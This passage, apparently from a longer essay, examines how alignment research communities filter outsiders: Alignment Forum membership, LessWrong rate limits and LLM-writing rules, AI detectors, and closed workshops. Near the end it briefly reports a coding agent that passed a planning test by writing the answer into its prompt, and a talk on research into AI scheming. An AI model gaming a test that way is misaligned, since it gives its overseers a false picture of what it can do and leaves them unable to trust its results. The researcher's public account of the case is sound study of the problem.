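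The fourth concern was LessWrong's public image. The site prominently featured essays by Scott Alexander, a blogger whom Hase admired but who had become controversial after the *New York Times* wrote about him. Hase feared that AI safety might one day become as politicised as climate change and that the association would then do real damage, though he admitted he might be worrying too much. Habryka called the concern valid and said the team had knowingly accepted the risk, so the two men disagreed mainly about whether the association was worth it.

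### A journal, a committee or a conversation?

The argument over the second concern depended on what the Alignment Forum should be compared with. Hase compared it with journals and conferences. He said no academic discussion was closed in his sense, because anyone could in theory get a paper accepted, attend the conference and take part. He said it had been easier to get one of his safety papers into an AI conference, and discuss it there, than to get his survey onto the Alignment Forum.

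Habryka thought that this confused membership with publication. He compared membership to a seat on a conference's programme committee (the group that chooses the papers), which is also hard to get and awarded through an opaque process. He thought the equivalent of submitting a paper was posting on LessWrong and perhaps messaging an administrator, which took far less effort. Readers could also reply to a post, which was close to impossible with a journal article. And someone outside a university would find it much harder to get to a conference and make connections there than to open a LessWrong account.

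Shah agreed with Habryka about the facts but not about how academics would see them. Anyone can submit to a conference, while the Alignment Forum's stated policy was that only members could post. Shah offered two arguments in the forum's defense. The first was that it could be seen as a version of the conversations researchers have with each other at a conference, which are normally private. But he thought this didn't fit Hase's survey, which was close to something a journal might publish. The second was that conferences are less open than they look, because reviewers expect authors to follow customs that have little to do with quality and that only insiders know. He thought few academics would accept this argument.

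He then proposed that everyone stop using the word "closed". He had always thought the forum made alignment discussion more publicly readable than academic work, and he now believed it was also more publicly writable. He hadn't believed this before because he hadn't thought of a LessWrong post as a submission, or known that anyone was carefully deciding which posts to promote. He still expected academics to disagree.

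Shah's distinction resolves most of the disagreement, but it leaves out a difference that probably mattered more to Hase. A journal owes its authors a decision, though it may take months and come with a rude review. Habryka was right that LessWrong was easier to write for than any journal, but nobody there owed an author a decision about the Alignment Forum, so Hase had no dependable way of getting an answer, as he said.

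### Whether newcomers should have read the manual

The AI Alignment Forum's 2018 FAQ, which moderators kept at the top of the front page, told non-members to take part through LessWrong. One commenter couldn't see how anyone could be confused when the only pinned post explained this, and said that people who didn't read it had themselves to blame. A member of the forum replied that they had read a bunch of posts there and never noticed that one.

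Steven Byrnes, who posted on the Alignment Forum, pointed out that visitors who hadn't logged in saw a comment box with a submit button. Habryka explained that the site then asked them to log in, and if they turned out not to be members, the box vanished and there was no obvious way to get the text back. He called this a terrible experience and promised to fix it. Another commenter had logged in and found a message saying that an administrator had to approve them, with no mention of LessWrong.

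Byrnes had been planning to end some of his posts with his email address or a link to the LessWrong copy, so outsiders could reach him. An academic who tried to correct a post and lost the text wouldn't have known whether the forum had rejected them or malfunctioned, and most people in that position presumably leave.

### What changed afterwards

The complaint partly worked. Habryka had argued that if the team rejected submissions without explanation, people would feel angry and powerless. Hase replied that this described the existing system. He thought that people would be less angry the more explanation they got, as long as the site told them what to expect. If it promised a "one-sentence reason for non-promotion (and no more!)", he said, they might complain about the policy, but surely they would be angrier with no reason at all.

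Habryka then drafted almost exactly that, in a plan for the submission queue that the team opened in August 2021. He described it as a trial and said he would undo it if the team couldn't keep up. Elsewhere in the thread he had called the existing arrangement the better choice, so the discussion seems to have changed his mind.

The team acted on some smaller requests too. Hase had said that the comparison between a member and a curator was a "huge shift" in how he understood the forum and that the site should state it clearly, which the revised guide, *Welcome & FAQ!*, does. Commenters had wanted explanations to appear when people needed them, and the AI Alignment Forum now tells non-members how submission works when they come to post. A reader suggested announcing the new queue in the guide's title, and someone answered that it was "maybe worth the extra words for now", but the title doesn't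 mention it today.

The standard for membership did not change. The guide gives no acceptance rate or examples of successful track records, and it leaves decisions about submissions to administrators. In the 2021 discussion, one user proposed letting members work through the queue, as experienced users do on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Habryka wanted his team to run it first and thought that volunteers might take over after a few months.

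The queue also did nothing about Hase's third and fourth concerns, and may have made them slightly worse. Everything an outsider submits appears on LessWrong, and anything the administrators reject appears only there, which is the outcome Hase had said he didn't want for his survey. Habryka saw the problem when he drafted the rules. He considered letting authors specify that a piece should appear on the Alignment Forum or nowhere, but thought this would be messy to build.

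In February 2026, Hase's profile on the Alignment Forum still listed only the 2021 survey. This doesn't prove that the refusal drove him away, since he may have had little more to say there or preferred to publish elsewhere.

### How far one case goes

The survey reached the Alignment Forum because Hase happened to have a co-author, Shen, who was a member. Hase himself was kept out, so the forum lost at least some of his replies to readers and whatever else he might have written there. Whether that counts as a wrongful exclusion depends on how good his later contributions would have been. The evidence is fairly favourable to him, because the moderator who turned him down praised the survey and doubted his own judgement of the field it covered. I would call it a small wrongful exclusion that was nearly a larger one, since without Shen the survey would probably not have appeared on the forum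 unless Hase had given way and posted it on LessWrong.

The case is much weaker evidence of how often this happened. Suppose 40 people applied in the months when Hase did. If he was the only one who would have added much, the team lost one useful member and avoided a lot of work. If ten others were as good, it was turning away a large part of the field's next generation. Either way, the public might well have seen only one complaint. Hase had a friend inside, a well-received survey and enough confidence to criticise the moderators under his own name. An applicant with none of these would more likely have given up quietly.

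There are a few signs that his confusion, at least, was common. Another LessWrong user complained that members seemed to choose haphazardly which of the user's posts to promote, and worried that visitors to the user's profile would get a misleading idea of their work. In the thread *how does one get invited to the alignment forum*, a new member asked the moderator who had approved them why they got in, because other people wanted to know and the new member couldn't tell them.

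## How did the open site come to filter its newcomers?

When Habryka defended the Alignment Forum to Hase in 2021, much of his case rested on LessWrong being open to anyone. Two years later, his team began filtering newcomers to LessWrong as well. In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* (April 2023), the moderators wrote that many people had been joining who seemed more interested in discussing AI than in any particular standards of discussion. They said this had been happening for a few years but had become much more extreme in the past few months. ChatGPT had been released about four months earlier. Some newcomers had read an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* and came to tell the regulars that they were in a doomsday cult.

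The team announced two immediate changes. Users would need a minimum karma of somewhere between 1 and 10 points to vote. A new user's comments would stay hidden by default until a moderator approved them.

Until then, the moderators had let through a lot of writing they thought was poor and simply downvoted it. One of them explained that month why this no longer worked. Any moderator will sometimes accept bad posts and reject good ones, and can only choose which mistake to make more often. Suppose a moderator catches four out of five bad posts. If ten arrive in a week, two get through and readers hardly notice, but if 100 arrive, 20 get through. Without better judgement, the moderator can get back down to two only by rejecting anything doubtful, including more of the good posts, so a newcomer's chances depend partly on how many other people post that week.

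### A first post as an application

The moderators compared LessWrong to a university, which has undergraduates still learning and professors doing original work, but doesn't admit everyone. They described a first post as "something like an admissions-essay". They advised newcomers to make their main point in about three sentences at the top, because moderators had many posts to read and little time for each. Fiction and long manifestos were likely to be rejected.

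Posts about AI faced a higher bar than most because there were so many of them. The moderator recommended that people whose AI posts had fallen short spend about 16 hours on background reading, though the reading list didn't exist yet, and then about four hours on serious thought. In those four hours, they should find one smaller question they couldn't answer and make some progress on it before writing another post. The moderator was basically happy to lose people who seemed confused and wouldn't put in the 20 hours.

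Twenty hours is a modest requirement for someone who wants to change researchers' minds, but an odd one for a person who already works in the field, because it partly tests whether they have read the same things as the regulars. Hase had presumably spent far more than 20 hours on interpretability by 2021, but he had spent them on conference papers. Under the 2023 rules, his first post would have waited for approval by moderators who expected contributors to have absorbed the Sequences. The team listed how this should work for the Alignment Forum as an open question.

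Some newcomers preferred the stricter system. One whose early posts had attracted downvotes and criticism called the experience jarring, and would much rather have had a clear rejection and some friendly advice than "a death by a thousand cuts". Downvotes also filter newcomers, but more publicly than rejection does. However, the team couldn't supply the friendly advice. In a draft notice for rejected writers, the moderators said they read most messages but wouldn't necessarily reply.

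### Rate limits and the reject pile

The moderators wanted something milder than a ban for people already on the site. For years they had kept a mental list of users who seemed to need some sort of intervention. Banning them felt too harsh, so the list grew, and eventually a moderator would give up and click "approve".

The compromise was a rate limit, which restricts how often someone can post or comment. *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* (2023) describes a version that doesn't wait for a moderator. The software calculates a user's total karma, the net karma on their last 20 posts and comments, and how much of that they received in the past month. It then restricts users whom others have heavily downvoted. Users' votes for their own writing don't count towards the recent total.

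Votes on LessWrong have different weights, which gives established users some control over how much newer ones can say. Suppose 19 of a user's last 20 comments earned a point each, but three veterans, each with 25,000 karma, gave the other comment strong downvotes worth ten points apiece. The user's recent total would be minus 11. The rules are meant to catch people whom many others have downvoted, so three votes may not trigger a limit. Still, when the Effective Altruism Forum adopted the same limits, a user there worried that one or two bad comments in 20 could count for too much, and asked for a prompt appeal to a human moderator.

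Limits on commenting are gentler than bans in some respects. Someone limited to one comment every three days can still object to the limit, and Habryka has found that lifting a limit causes much less trouble than lifting a ban. But limits are also easier to impose without much thought. In 2023, a colleague of his worried that some of the limits were "80% of a ban" without feeling that way to the moderators.

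The team's best idea for holding itself accountable was to publish what it rejected. *[New] Rejected Content Section* (2023) announced public pages of rejected posts and comments, usually with some explanation of the decision. Anyone could search them for good work that the moderators had wrongly rejected, or check whether their decisions were fair. A writer who disagreed with a rejection could message the team. One moderator hoped that most visitors to the pages would be glad the rejected material wasn't on LessWrong.

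Publishing rejected posts is an improvement on most admission systems, including the Alignment Forum's, because a sceptic can read a hundred of them and count the good ones. The work would be dull, and the people best able to recognise a good post about alignment have the least time for it. Publishing rejections also embarrasses the writers. The moderators acknowledged this and had no good solution, though a user suggested leaving out the names.

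### Who decides, and who can appeal?

In April 2024 a user whom the team had rate-limited started a public thread about the recent "bans", most of which were in fact rate limits. In his reply, Habryka explained how he moderates. He said he didn't give much weight to whether someone was sincerely trying, because plenty of people tried hard and still didn't suit the site. He would limit people whose comments added more noise than value, even if the comments weren't actively bad. He had found that personal feedback rarely helped after the first attempt or two, except with teenagers and people still learning English. He said he owed explanations to old users but mostly not to new ones: "You do not by default have the right to be here".

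By his account, LessWrong had something like case law, built up from one dispute to the next, rather than a set of laws. He thought that if he drew clear lines, people would go as close to them as they could.

The user who had started the thread replied that nobody had ever mentioned a duty to be worth the moderators' time. The user also said that a site about rationality ought to decide on evidence it could write down, and that without such evidence it was a "private fiefdom". Habryka showed messages in which the team had told the user that most people weren't finding the comments helpful enough, and that the rate limit was a warning. The user hadn't understood them that way. Another rate-limited user guessed that a bad April Fool's joke was the cause, and apologised for the joke.

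That second user's guess may have been wrong, and people can't improve if they don't know what they did. Habryka's reason for not telling them is that feedback seldom works, but he bases this on giving it to people he already thought were doing badly. He did invite anyone worried about a limit to ask him for a frank opinion. The user who started the thread claimed never to have had a reply through the site's chat.

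Habryka gave a much fuller account of his authority in August 2025, in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*. Achmiz had been on LessWrong longer than any of its current moderators and had built GreaterWrong, an alternative way of reading the site. He was also one of the users others complained about most. In almost every one of the previous seven years, Habryka had spent around a hundred hours trying to change how Achmiz commented, and he now banned Achmiz for three years.

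According to Habryka, Achmiz would ask an author a short question implying that the post was deficient, find the answer inadequate, and ask again. Habryka guessed that a proper answer takes about five times as long to write as the criticism, so one persistent critic can wear out almost any author. After a few rounds only a handful of committed people were still voting, and the author would get the impression that much of LessWrong hated them. Many wouldn't post again. The moderators had tried warnings, a three-month limit of three comments per post per week, and encouraging authors to block Achmiz from their own posts. Achmiz and others called authors who blocked him cowards.

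Habryka borrowed an argument from the economics of crime to justify a long ban. If someone gains G from an offence and has a probability p of being caught, a penalty C deters them only if p × C is greater than G. If the gain is 10 and the offender is caught one time in five, the penalty has to be above 50. Veiled hostility is hard to prove, so he thought it should be punished more harshly than open insults.

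The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't account for innocent people who are punished. Offences that are hard to detect usually also leave ambiguous evidence, so moderators will sometimes punish someone who was only asking questions. Harsher penalties make those mistakes more harmful. Courts deal with this by requiring more proof for serious charges. Habryka considered something like a court, with independent judges, but decided against it. He thought that good judges would be expensive and that committee members tend not to try very hard because they have little at stake. He preferred to make the decisions himself and be accountable for them. Anyone who disagreed could leave, complain, or try to persuade Yudkowsky or the board of Lightcone to replace him. Beyond that, he wrote, "there is no higher appeals process".

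A user commenting under *Banning Said Achmiz* called the decision "a critical step backwards for this site". The most thorough objection was *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*, published the following May by Achmiz's friend Zack M. Davis (2026). Davis argued that Habryka treated criticism as a kind of punishment and hardly asked whether Achmiz's criticisms were correct. He also considered a site-wide ban unnecessary because authors who disliked the criticisms could already block Achmiz. Davis recalled that when the current team relaunched LessWrong in 2017, Habryka had endorsed having one central place for the community's conversation. He thought it was inconsistent to now tell people that they could always talk somewhere else.

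Habryka had a partial answer to the point about blocking, since authors who tried it had faced public abuse. He has less of an answer to the last point, at least for alignment. The Alignment Forum's designers made LessWrong the way in, so an outsider who wants to join the forum can't go elsewhere.

Newcomers had little stake in the quarrel, but it shows how much more due process established users get. Achmiz had years of warnings, a 9,000-word explanation and two weeks to answer it publicly, while a first-time writer gets a standard notice.

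### Text that nobody quite wrote

By 2025 the moderators also had to deal with submissions written by large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, which could produce a plausible LessWrong post in seconds. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025) allowed established users to write with an LLM's help if they added significant value, checked and vouched for everything, and avoided the typical style of an AI assistant. As a rough guide, they should spend at least a minute on every 50 words. They could also put unedited AI text in a labelled section that readers had to click to open.

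First-time writers couldn't use any AI-generated text. An AI agent normally needed a human partner with an existing account, but it could submit alone if it had little-known information that would substantially improve humanity's prospects, even when somebody wanted that information kept secret.

The moderators later admitted that the rule against an AI style had amounted to a ban on AI writing, and that they had enforced it fairly consistently against new users but "very inconsistently" against existing ones. They replaced it in March 2026, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, but kept the section on AI agents. "LLM output" now means text that an LLM wrote or substantially edited, including text that an LLM drafted and a person revised. It doesn't include lightly edited text, code, or a person's own account of something they researched with an LLM. LLM output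 must go in a special block that names the model, or in one of the older folding sections if that section contains only LLM output.

Software checks whether people comply. It already rejected new users' posts that looked too much like AI writing, and the team extended this to established users and lowered the threshold. The blocks don't help newcomers much, because the moderators warned that they would probably reject a first post that consisted largely of them.

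The main justification came from an essay by another LessWrong user, who argued that text from an LLM is not testimony. When someone tells us something, we care about what they noticed, how sure they are and what they would say if we asked, as well as the words themselves. The essay held that LLM text had no mind behind it, as of 2025, that could have noticed or been sure of anything. The moderators didn't think they needed that premise, because it was enough that the named author hadn't written the sentence. If a reader asked why the author was so confident of a claim, the author might look again and find that they weren't. Habryka gave the example of phrases such as "I was surprised by", which report an experience that perhaps nobody had.

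Another moderator cared more about a different kind of vouching, in which writing a sentence by hand shows at least that the author thought it was worth the effort. Readers rely on that when they choose what to read, and LLMs remove the effort. This seems the better argument for an automatic filter because it explains why volume matters. A site can survive a few authors who misstate their own confidence, but it struggles when posts take almost no effort to write and still take ten minutes each to read.

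Neel Nanda, a well-known interpretability researcher, objected that the new rule would apply to his own posts. He often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of his past writing, and edits the result. He thought the rule would have required him to label several of his most popular posts as LLM output, and that readers would take the label as a reason to ignore them. He would rather have broken the rule or published on his own blog. He suggested a scale showing how much an LLM had contributed, or a statement that the author stood by the piece as if they had written every word.

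Habryka didn't trust authors to make that judgement. He said new users made such statements every day about posts that were mostly slop, and a number of high-karma users had also been getting it wrong. But he hadn't been thinking of transcription when he considered the policy, and he was happy for Nanda to carry on. The moderators had run Nanda's posts through their detector, and all scored zero.

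That score settled the matter for Nanda, but it also shows what the filter measures. Nanda said an LLM had contributed substantially to those posts, yet the software detected none of this. It responds to prose that still sounds like an LLM, so whether LLM-assisted writing passes depends on how skillfully it is edited. This may be roughly what the moderators want, since one of them said that posts like Nanda's were fine if readers couldn't tell the difference. But the written rule says something else, and a newcomer who takes its definition literally will put honest work in a block that probably gets it rejected. Another user concluded that Nanda was held to a different rule from everybody else. That is a bit unfair, since the detector would have given the same score to a stranger's post, but Nanda did have the advantage of being able to ask in public and get an answer from the head of the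 site.

One reader thought the blocks were a fine idea, "because then I'll know who to ignore". Several readers had trouble seeing them, since only a slightly different typeface and two small markers set them apart. Habryka had made them subtle so that people wouldn't mind using them.

Another objection was that the policy targets the wrong thing. One commenter said they cared less about who had chosen the words than about whether an LLM had supplied the facts. The moderators had earlier highlighted a post on solar storms whose author had used LLMs in the research. A reader then showed it to an expert, who said most of its plasma physics was wrong. One moderator conceded it probably contained more errors than they would have wanted, but still thought its main argument was fine. The March 2026 rules wouldn't have stopped that post if a human had written the sentences.

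### How many people does the filter stop?

Nobody seems to have published a full count of submissions and rejections, but there are partial figures. One moderator described getting about a dozen obviously AI-written posts a day, and linked to 12 from the previous 12 hours. The team spent five to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting these, or roughly 25 to 75 seconds each. In early 2026 a user counted 507 accepted posts for February on the public pages, and found only about 12 cases in six months where a moderator, rather than the software, had rejected a post for AI writing. If a dozen a day was still typical, the site was rejecting perhaps two AI-written posts for every three posts of any kind that it accepted.

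Because the software makes most of these decisions, its error rate matters a great deal. *A Letter to the Editor*, a newcomer's post about the rejections, reported that companies selling AI detectors often claim to flag fewer than 1% of human texts by mistake, while independent studies have found rates of 10% or more. The newcomer said that two detectors had rated three of their own papers 55%, 60% and 70% likely to be AI-written, though they had used no AI on them. They blamed their formal style and lifelong fondness for dashes, and asked for "quality control, not a purity test".

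If 100 newcomers write their own posts, a detector with a 1% error rate would wrongly stop about one of them, and a detector with a 10% error rate about ten. LessWrong appears to use Pangram, which is not one of the two detectors the letter's author tried. Moderators of another forum have found Pangram remarkably accurate, so its error rate may be closer to 1%. LessWrong's standard rejection notice suggests that the moderators know they can't be sure. It is headed "Not obviously not Language Model" and invites writers who did their own work to send a message convincing the team that they are real people. Those writers now have to prove themselves without a track record.

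Some users feared that the rules would drive away a new sort of researcher. One argued that anyone who got an AI to do good alignment research would then have to persuade people to read it in a box marked as AI text. A moderator answered that models couldn't yet do such research without an expert, and that when they could, the first results would most likely come from the big AI companies. This was a judgement about early 2026, and the team doesn't regard the policy as permanent. Habryka has guessed that something big will have to change within a year or two.

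### The Effective Altruism Forum's labels

The Effective Altruism Forum, a related site where people discuss how to do the most good, has the same problem but chose a milder solution. At first it asked authors to disclose AI writing, but people who had used an LLM only for research added needless warnings, and some who had posted nearly raw AI text claimed to have edited it substantially. On 3 July 2026 the moderators replaced disclosure with labels assigned by Pangram. Posts can now be labelled partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, and the moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. Authors can see the label while drafting and dispute it afterwards.

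| | LessWrong, from March 2026 | Effective Altruism Forum, from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who identifies AI text | The author, with software checking | Software |
| What happens to AI text outside a marked block | Automatic rejection above a threshold | A label on the post |
| Cost of a false alarm | The post doesn't appear until the author persuades a moderator | The post appears with a wrong label |
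| Who decides whether it's worth reading | Moderators first, then readers | Mostly readers |

The label does less harm to a newcomer whom the software misjudges, but it leaves readers with more to sort through. The forum's moderators say they will change their approach if low-effort AI posts keep increasing or good authors start to lose interest.

The person who ran that forum until 2026 had already come to favour stricter moderation. In a farewell post, they wrote that the hands-off approach of 2021 no longer suited the site because they had stopped trusting the community to correct itself. They wanted to copy LessWrong's rejected-posts feature, even though fewer people would post in the short term, and would be happier with a smaller and healthier forum. Staff time spent on the forum had fallen from about five full-time jobs to one and a half, so, as on LessWrong, the people in charge wanted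 more filtering but had less time to do it by hand.

### Two gates in a row

An outsider with a good idea about alignment now has to get a post past a detector and a moderator before anyone on the Alignment Forum can promote it. Suppose 95% of good first posts get past the detector, moderators approve 80% of those, and members promote 30% of the approved posts. About 23% of good first posts would then reach the Alignment Forum.

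In this example, promotion causes most of the loss. If LessWrong dropped both of its own checks and nothing else changed, the share would rise only to 30%. It might well fall instead, because the few members who promote posts would have to search through far more bad posts to find the good ones. This is the best argument for filtering newcomers, and it is a strong one for a site that receives a dozen AI-written posts a day.

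A mistaken rejection by LessWrong harms a writer more than one by the Alignment Forum. Work that the Alignment Forum turns down stays on LessWrong, where specialists can still find it, whereas work that LessWrong turns down is visible only on a page of rejected submissions. The 2018 design allowed a high bar for the Alignment Forum because LessWrong was open. Since April 2023, that justification has applied mainly to people who have already had something approved on LessWrong. Even the 2021 submission queue depends on such approval, since a moderator presumably has to approve a first-time writer's submission before it can appear on LessWrong.

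Since March 2026, the open site has automatically rejected AI text in posts by established users as well as newcomers. Because the two sites share their posts, the software can presumably now block a member's work, which no reviewer could do before. Members can get a mistake corrected much more easily than newcomers can, since the moderators know who they are.

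## What do closed workshops, private channels and selective reading groups add?

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum filter what people have already written. Much of the thinking happens earlier, when someone wants to try a half-formed idea on a colleague before defending it in public. Alignment researchers have done a good deal of this in workshops, shared offices and private chat channels, where someone chooses who takes part and outsiders usually learn only what the participants publish.

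### MIRI's summer fellows and weekend workshops

MIRI's summer programme, whose blogging days brought some people onto the Alignment Forum, was a retreat that lasted about two weeks. MIRI ran it with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that taught reasoning techniques. CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* (2019) advertised it to mathematicians and programmers with a serious interest in alignment. Participants would get some of CFAR's material, an overview of MIRI's view of AI safety, and several days of research alongside MIRI staff.

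Applicants to MSFP 2019 filled in a form, and some had one or two video interviews. In MIRI's *MSFP 2019 participant application* (2019), the organisers said they wanted "an overall sense of you as a person and as a thinker". A criterion that broad lets in people without degrees or publications. It also makes it easy for selectors to prefer applicants who think like them, and hard for anyone else to notice that preference.

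According to MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019), 50 people applied for 20 places in 2017 and more than 170 applied for 30 places in 2018. An applicant's chance of getting a place therefore fell from 40% to under 18%.

The programme left a better public record than one might expect. On 22 August 2019, the organisers gave every attendee the day to write up ideas for the Alignment Forum, and *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (Pace, 2019) collects the results. The highlights in MIRI's *September 2019 Newsletter* (2019) include Daniel Kokotajlo's post on "commitment races", in which rivals hurry to commit to a course of action before the others can, and Evan Hubinger's post on corrigibility, meaning an AI system's readiness to let people correct it. Anyone could read and criticise these posts within hours, but only people on the programme could get help from MIRI's staff while writing them.

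MIRI also ran eight shorter workshops in 2018, called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, and paid all of the participants' expenses. It wanted the workshops to produce good discussions and to help it find people who might join MIRI or another alignment group. One of that year's participants joined MIRI's staff, four became interns, and around ten more had good prospects of being hired within a year.

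*AIRCS Workshop How I failed to be recruited at MIRI* is an account by a participant who had come hoping for a job. On the last night, a recruiter told staff and participants how much he enjoyed recruiting and how hard it was to find suitable people. The applicant, who was still waiting for an answer, found this extremely awkward. A staff member later replied that they had needed to talk to colleagues before deciding. That is reasonable, but it shows a weakness in using one event for both recruitment and open discussion. People speak freely in private because a stupid remark won't be held against them later, and someone hoping for a job there can't count on that.

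Some smaller meetings drew on people who were already at alignment organisations. In August 2018, MIRI's research interns spent a weekend discussing the foundations of the field with interns from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. CHAI (2018) listed 13 participants, 12 of them from the two organisations. The weekend was presumably a cheap and pleasant way for young researchers to meet. But people without one of these internships missed it, along with any later benefit from the contacts made there.

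### Who may repeat what

Organisers of closed meetings often invoke the Chatham House Rule, which began at the London international affairs institute of that name. Under the rule, participants may use the information they receive but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or any other participant.

Suppose an engineer tells a meeting held under the Chatham House Rule that her company skipped a safety test to meet a release date. Anyone present can write the next day that an AI company has done this, but they can't name her or the company, or mention that she was there. In a small field, leaving out names can fail to hide the company. If only one company released a model that month, people can tell which company it was, so a conscientious listener has to keep quiet about the skipped test too. Chatham House allows for a stricter arrangement, "off the record", when the Rule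 isn't enough.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held an early and influential closed meeting on AI safety in San Juan in January 2015. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) had no media present and used what the organisers called "Chatham House Rules", under which nobody would share a person's talk or statements without permission. The actual Chatham House Rule lets participants share what was said but not identify the speakers or other attendees. FLI did nearly the reverse. It published a group photograph naming everyone in it, including Elon Musk, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Yudkowsky, but let speakers decide whether what they said could be shared. Several let FLI post their slides.

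The meeting was meant to identify promising research directions, and an open letter and a list of research priorities came out at about the same time. By 11 January, six days after the participants went home, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported more than 70 signatures from AI scientists and safety researchers. CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, had helped to support the conference. The Future of Life Institute's longer *Research survey* thanks a workshop in Oxford that had analysed and extended MIRI's technical agenda. Outsiders could therefore see the conclusions and some of the acknowledgements, but little of the argument that led to those conclusions.

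FLI's next big conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, was more open about its talks. The organisers had a "FrieNDA", a friendly version of a non-disclosure agreement. Conn (2017) explained in *Beneficial AI 2017* that FLI would post videos and slides only with the speaker's approval, but expected to post almost everything.

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the institute asked the participants it had invited to agree on principles for AI. The organisers drew up a first list from existing reports, surveyed the attendees before the meeting, and revised the list. At Asilomar, small groups rewrote the principles, sometimes producing several competing versions of one. The organisers then surveyed everyone on every version and kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants.

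A 90% threshold is demanding, but whether a principle meets it depends on who is invited. Suppose 140 of 150 guests support a principle, which is 93%. If the organisers had invited ten more opponents, support would have been 87.5% and the principle would have failed. Later supporters had even less influence. The California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), a resolution endorsing the principles, counted more than 5,700 signatures from researchers and other leaders. Most of those people could accept or ignore the text, but it was too late to change it.

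The Future of Life Institute published some of its guests' disagreements. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, accepted the principle that nobody should assume a firm upper limit on what AI will be able to do, but complained that it seemed to imply an immediate danger of superhuman AI. He was much more worried about jobs and terrorism. The institute printed his comments beside the principle, where readers would find them more easily than in most conference proceedings.

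### FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, runs the main current series of alignment workshops. Its list of *Past Events* gives 80 participants for the first, in San Francisco in February 2023. The *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024) had 129 and the *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024) had 160. In Vienna the organisers also held an informal "unconference", which drew nearly 100 researchers, and an open social event, which drew around 250, more than the workshop itself.

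Would-be participants send an expression of interest saying what they have done, what they hope to get from the event and whom they want to meet. *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026) is a newcomer's account of FAR.AI's London workshop. The newcomer came from a Cambridge fellowship that had accepted fewer than 1% of its applicants, and about 15% of the fellows who applied to the workshop received invitations. The newcomer knew of about four invited fellows, which would mean that some 27 had applied.

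The newcomer got a lot out of the two days. They were working on machine unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from an AI model, and wanted to measure whether the knowledge was gone or the model had only stopped expressing it. They had three or four scheduled conversations a day and asked many people the same technical question. Some researchers responded by asking what exactly the newcomer was trying to find out, which was more useful than an answer. Two people separately recommended the same researcher, who knew the problem well and went through the project as if reviewing a paper. Over coffee, someone else suggested a possible collaboration.

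This is hard to do on a forum, where a post draws comments from whoever happens to read it. At a workshop, a person can tell from a brief remark what someone is stuck on and introduce them to someone who knows the answer. The newcomer thought selectivity helped because everyone had "already passed a certain bar" and so began with some trust. That may be true, but the organisers also gave everyone an app that listed the attendees and arranged meetings, and an open conference could use the same app. We can't tell from one enthusiastic account by someone who got in how much was due to the guest list, the app, or putting 200 people with similar interests in a building for two days.

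FAR.AI has strict rules about repeating conversations from its workshops but is fairly relaxed about talks. The *London Alignment Workshop* (2026), including messages on its app, was off the record by default. Participants could allow others to report a conversation, and speakers in the main room could put their remarks on the record. Journalists could attend if they wore badges. FAR.AI kept these rules for the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) in July.

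Many speakers evidently agreed to go on the record. FAR.AI's summary of the *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), which more than 200 people attended, describes 34 talks by named speakers and points to recordings on YouTube. In one, Christopher Summerfield of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute argued that research on AI scheming (systems that secretly pursue their own goals) may mislead because its methods are circular. The more detailed summary of the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* reports that Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT described how his own coding agent did very well on a planning test by writing the answer into the prompt. He admitted that he and the safety field had been slow to take this kind of cheating seriously. His public admission shows that candour doesn't always require privacy, though outsiders can't know what people said in private conversations at the workshops.

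The arrangements at these meetings differ more than the word "closed" suggests.

| Meeting | May a listener repeat what was said? | May they name the speaker? | What the public received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any meeting under the Chatham House Rule | Yes | No | Whatever participants choose to repeat |
| Puerto Rico, 2015 | With the speaker's permission | Names of participants were public | Some slides, a list of priorities, an open letter |
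| Asilomar, 2017 | Recordings needed the speaker's approval | Names of participants were public | Most talks, 23 principles |
| FAR.AI, London, 2026 | With explicit consent | With explicit consent | Summaries and recordings of talks |

The Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop, another FAR.AI event, combines the Chatham House Rule for participants with an off-the-record policy for the press. Researchers can therefore pass on ideas from the meeting, but journalists can't report them.

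Small workshops can also improve work before it becomes public. FAR.AI brought together scientists who had separately arrived at similar plans for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, and according to *Past Events* they produced a joint position paper. In February 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, held a workshop on proposals for "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how AI systems bargain that should leave no party worse off. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) credits outside guests with pointing out that the underlying concepts needed more work. Criticism from a few invited guests is kinder than criticism from strangers after publication, and probably comes sooner. However, a critic who wasn't invited might have found a more serious problem.

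### An office that its founders regretted

A shared office determines whom people have lunch with for months, whereas a workshop lasts only a few days. The team behind LessWrong opened the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on AI risk and related causes. Habryka and Pace gave their reasons for closing the offices in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), which consists largely of messages they had written for the offices' private Slack chat.

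Habryka estimated that 500 to 600 people had used the offices, including guests. More than 100 had roughly permanent access. Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month, and staff time brought the total to around $1.4 million a year. FAR.AI was one of three organisations with their main office there.

Pace said the team invited people whose work it respected and people in good standing in the effective altruism movement, for example because they had major funding or many readers. It kept out anyone who had broken important norms or who it thought would put others off, such as people without basic social skills. Good standing had dominated his choices over the previous year, but he no longer thought it a good sign of ethics or ability. He wanted "a far more discerning boundary" around anything he built in future.

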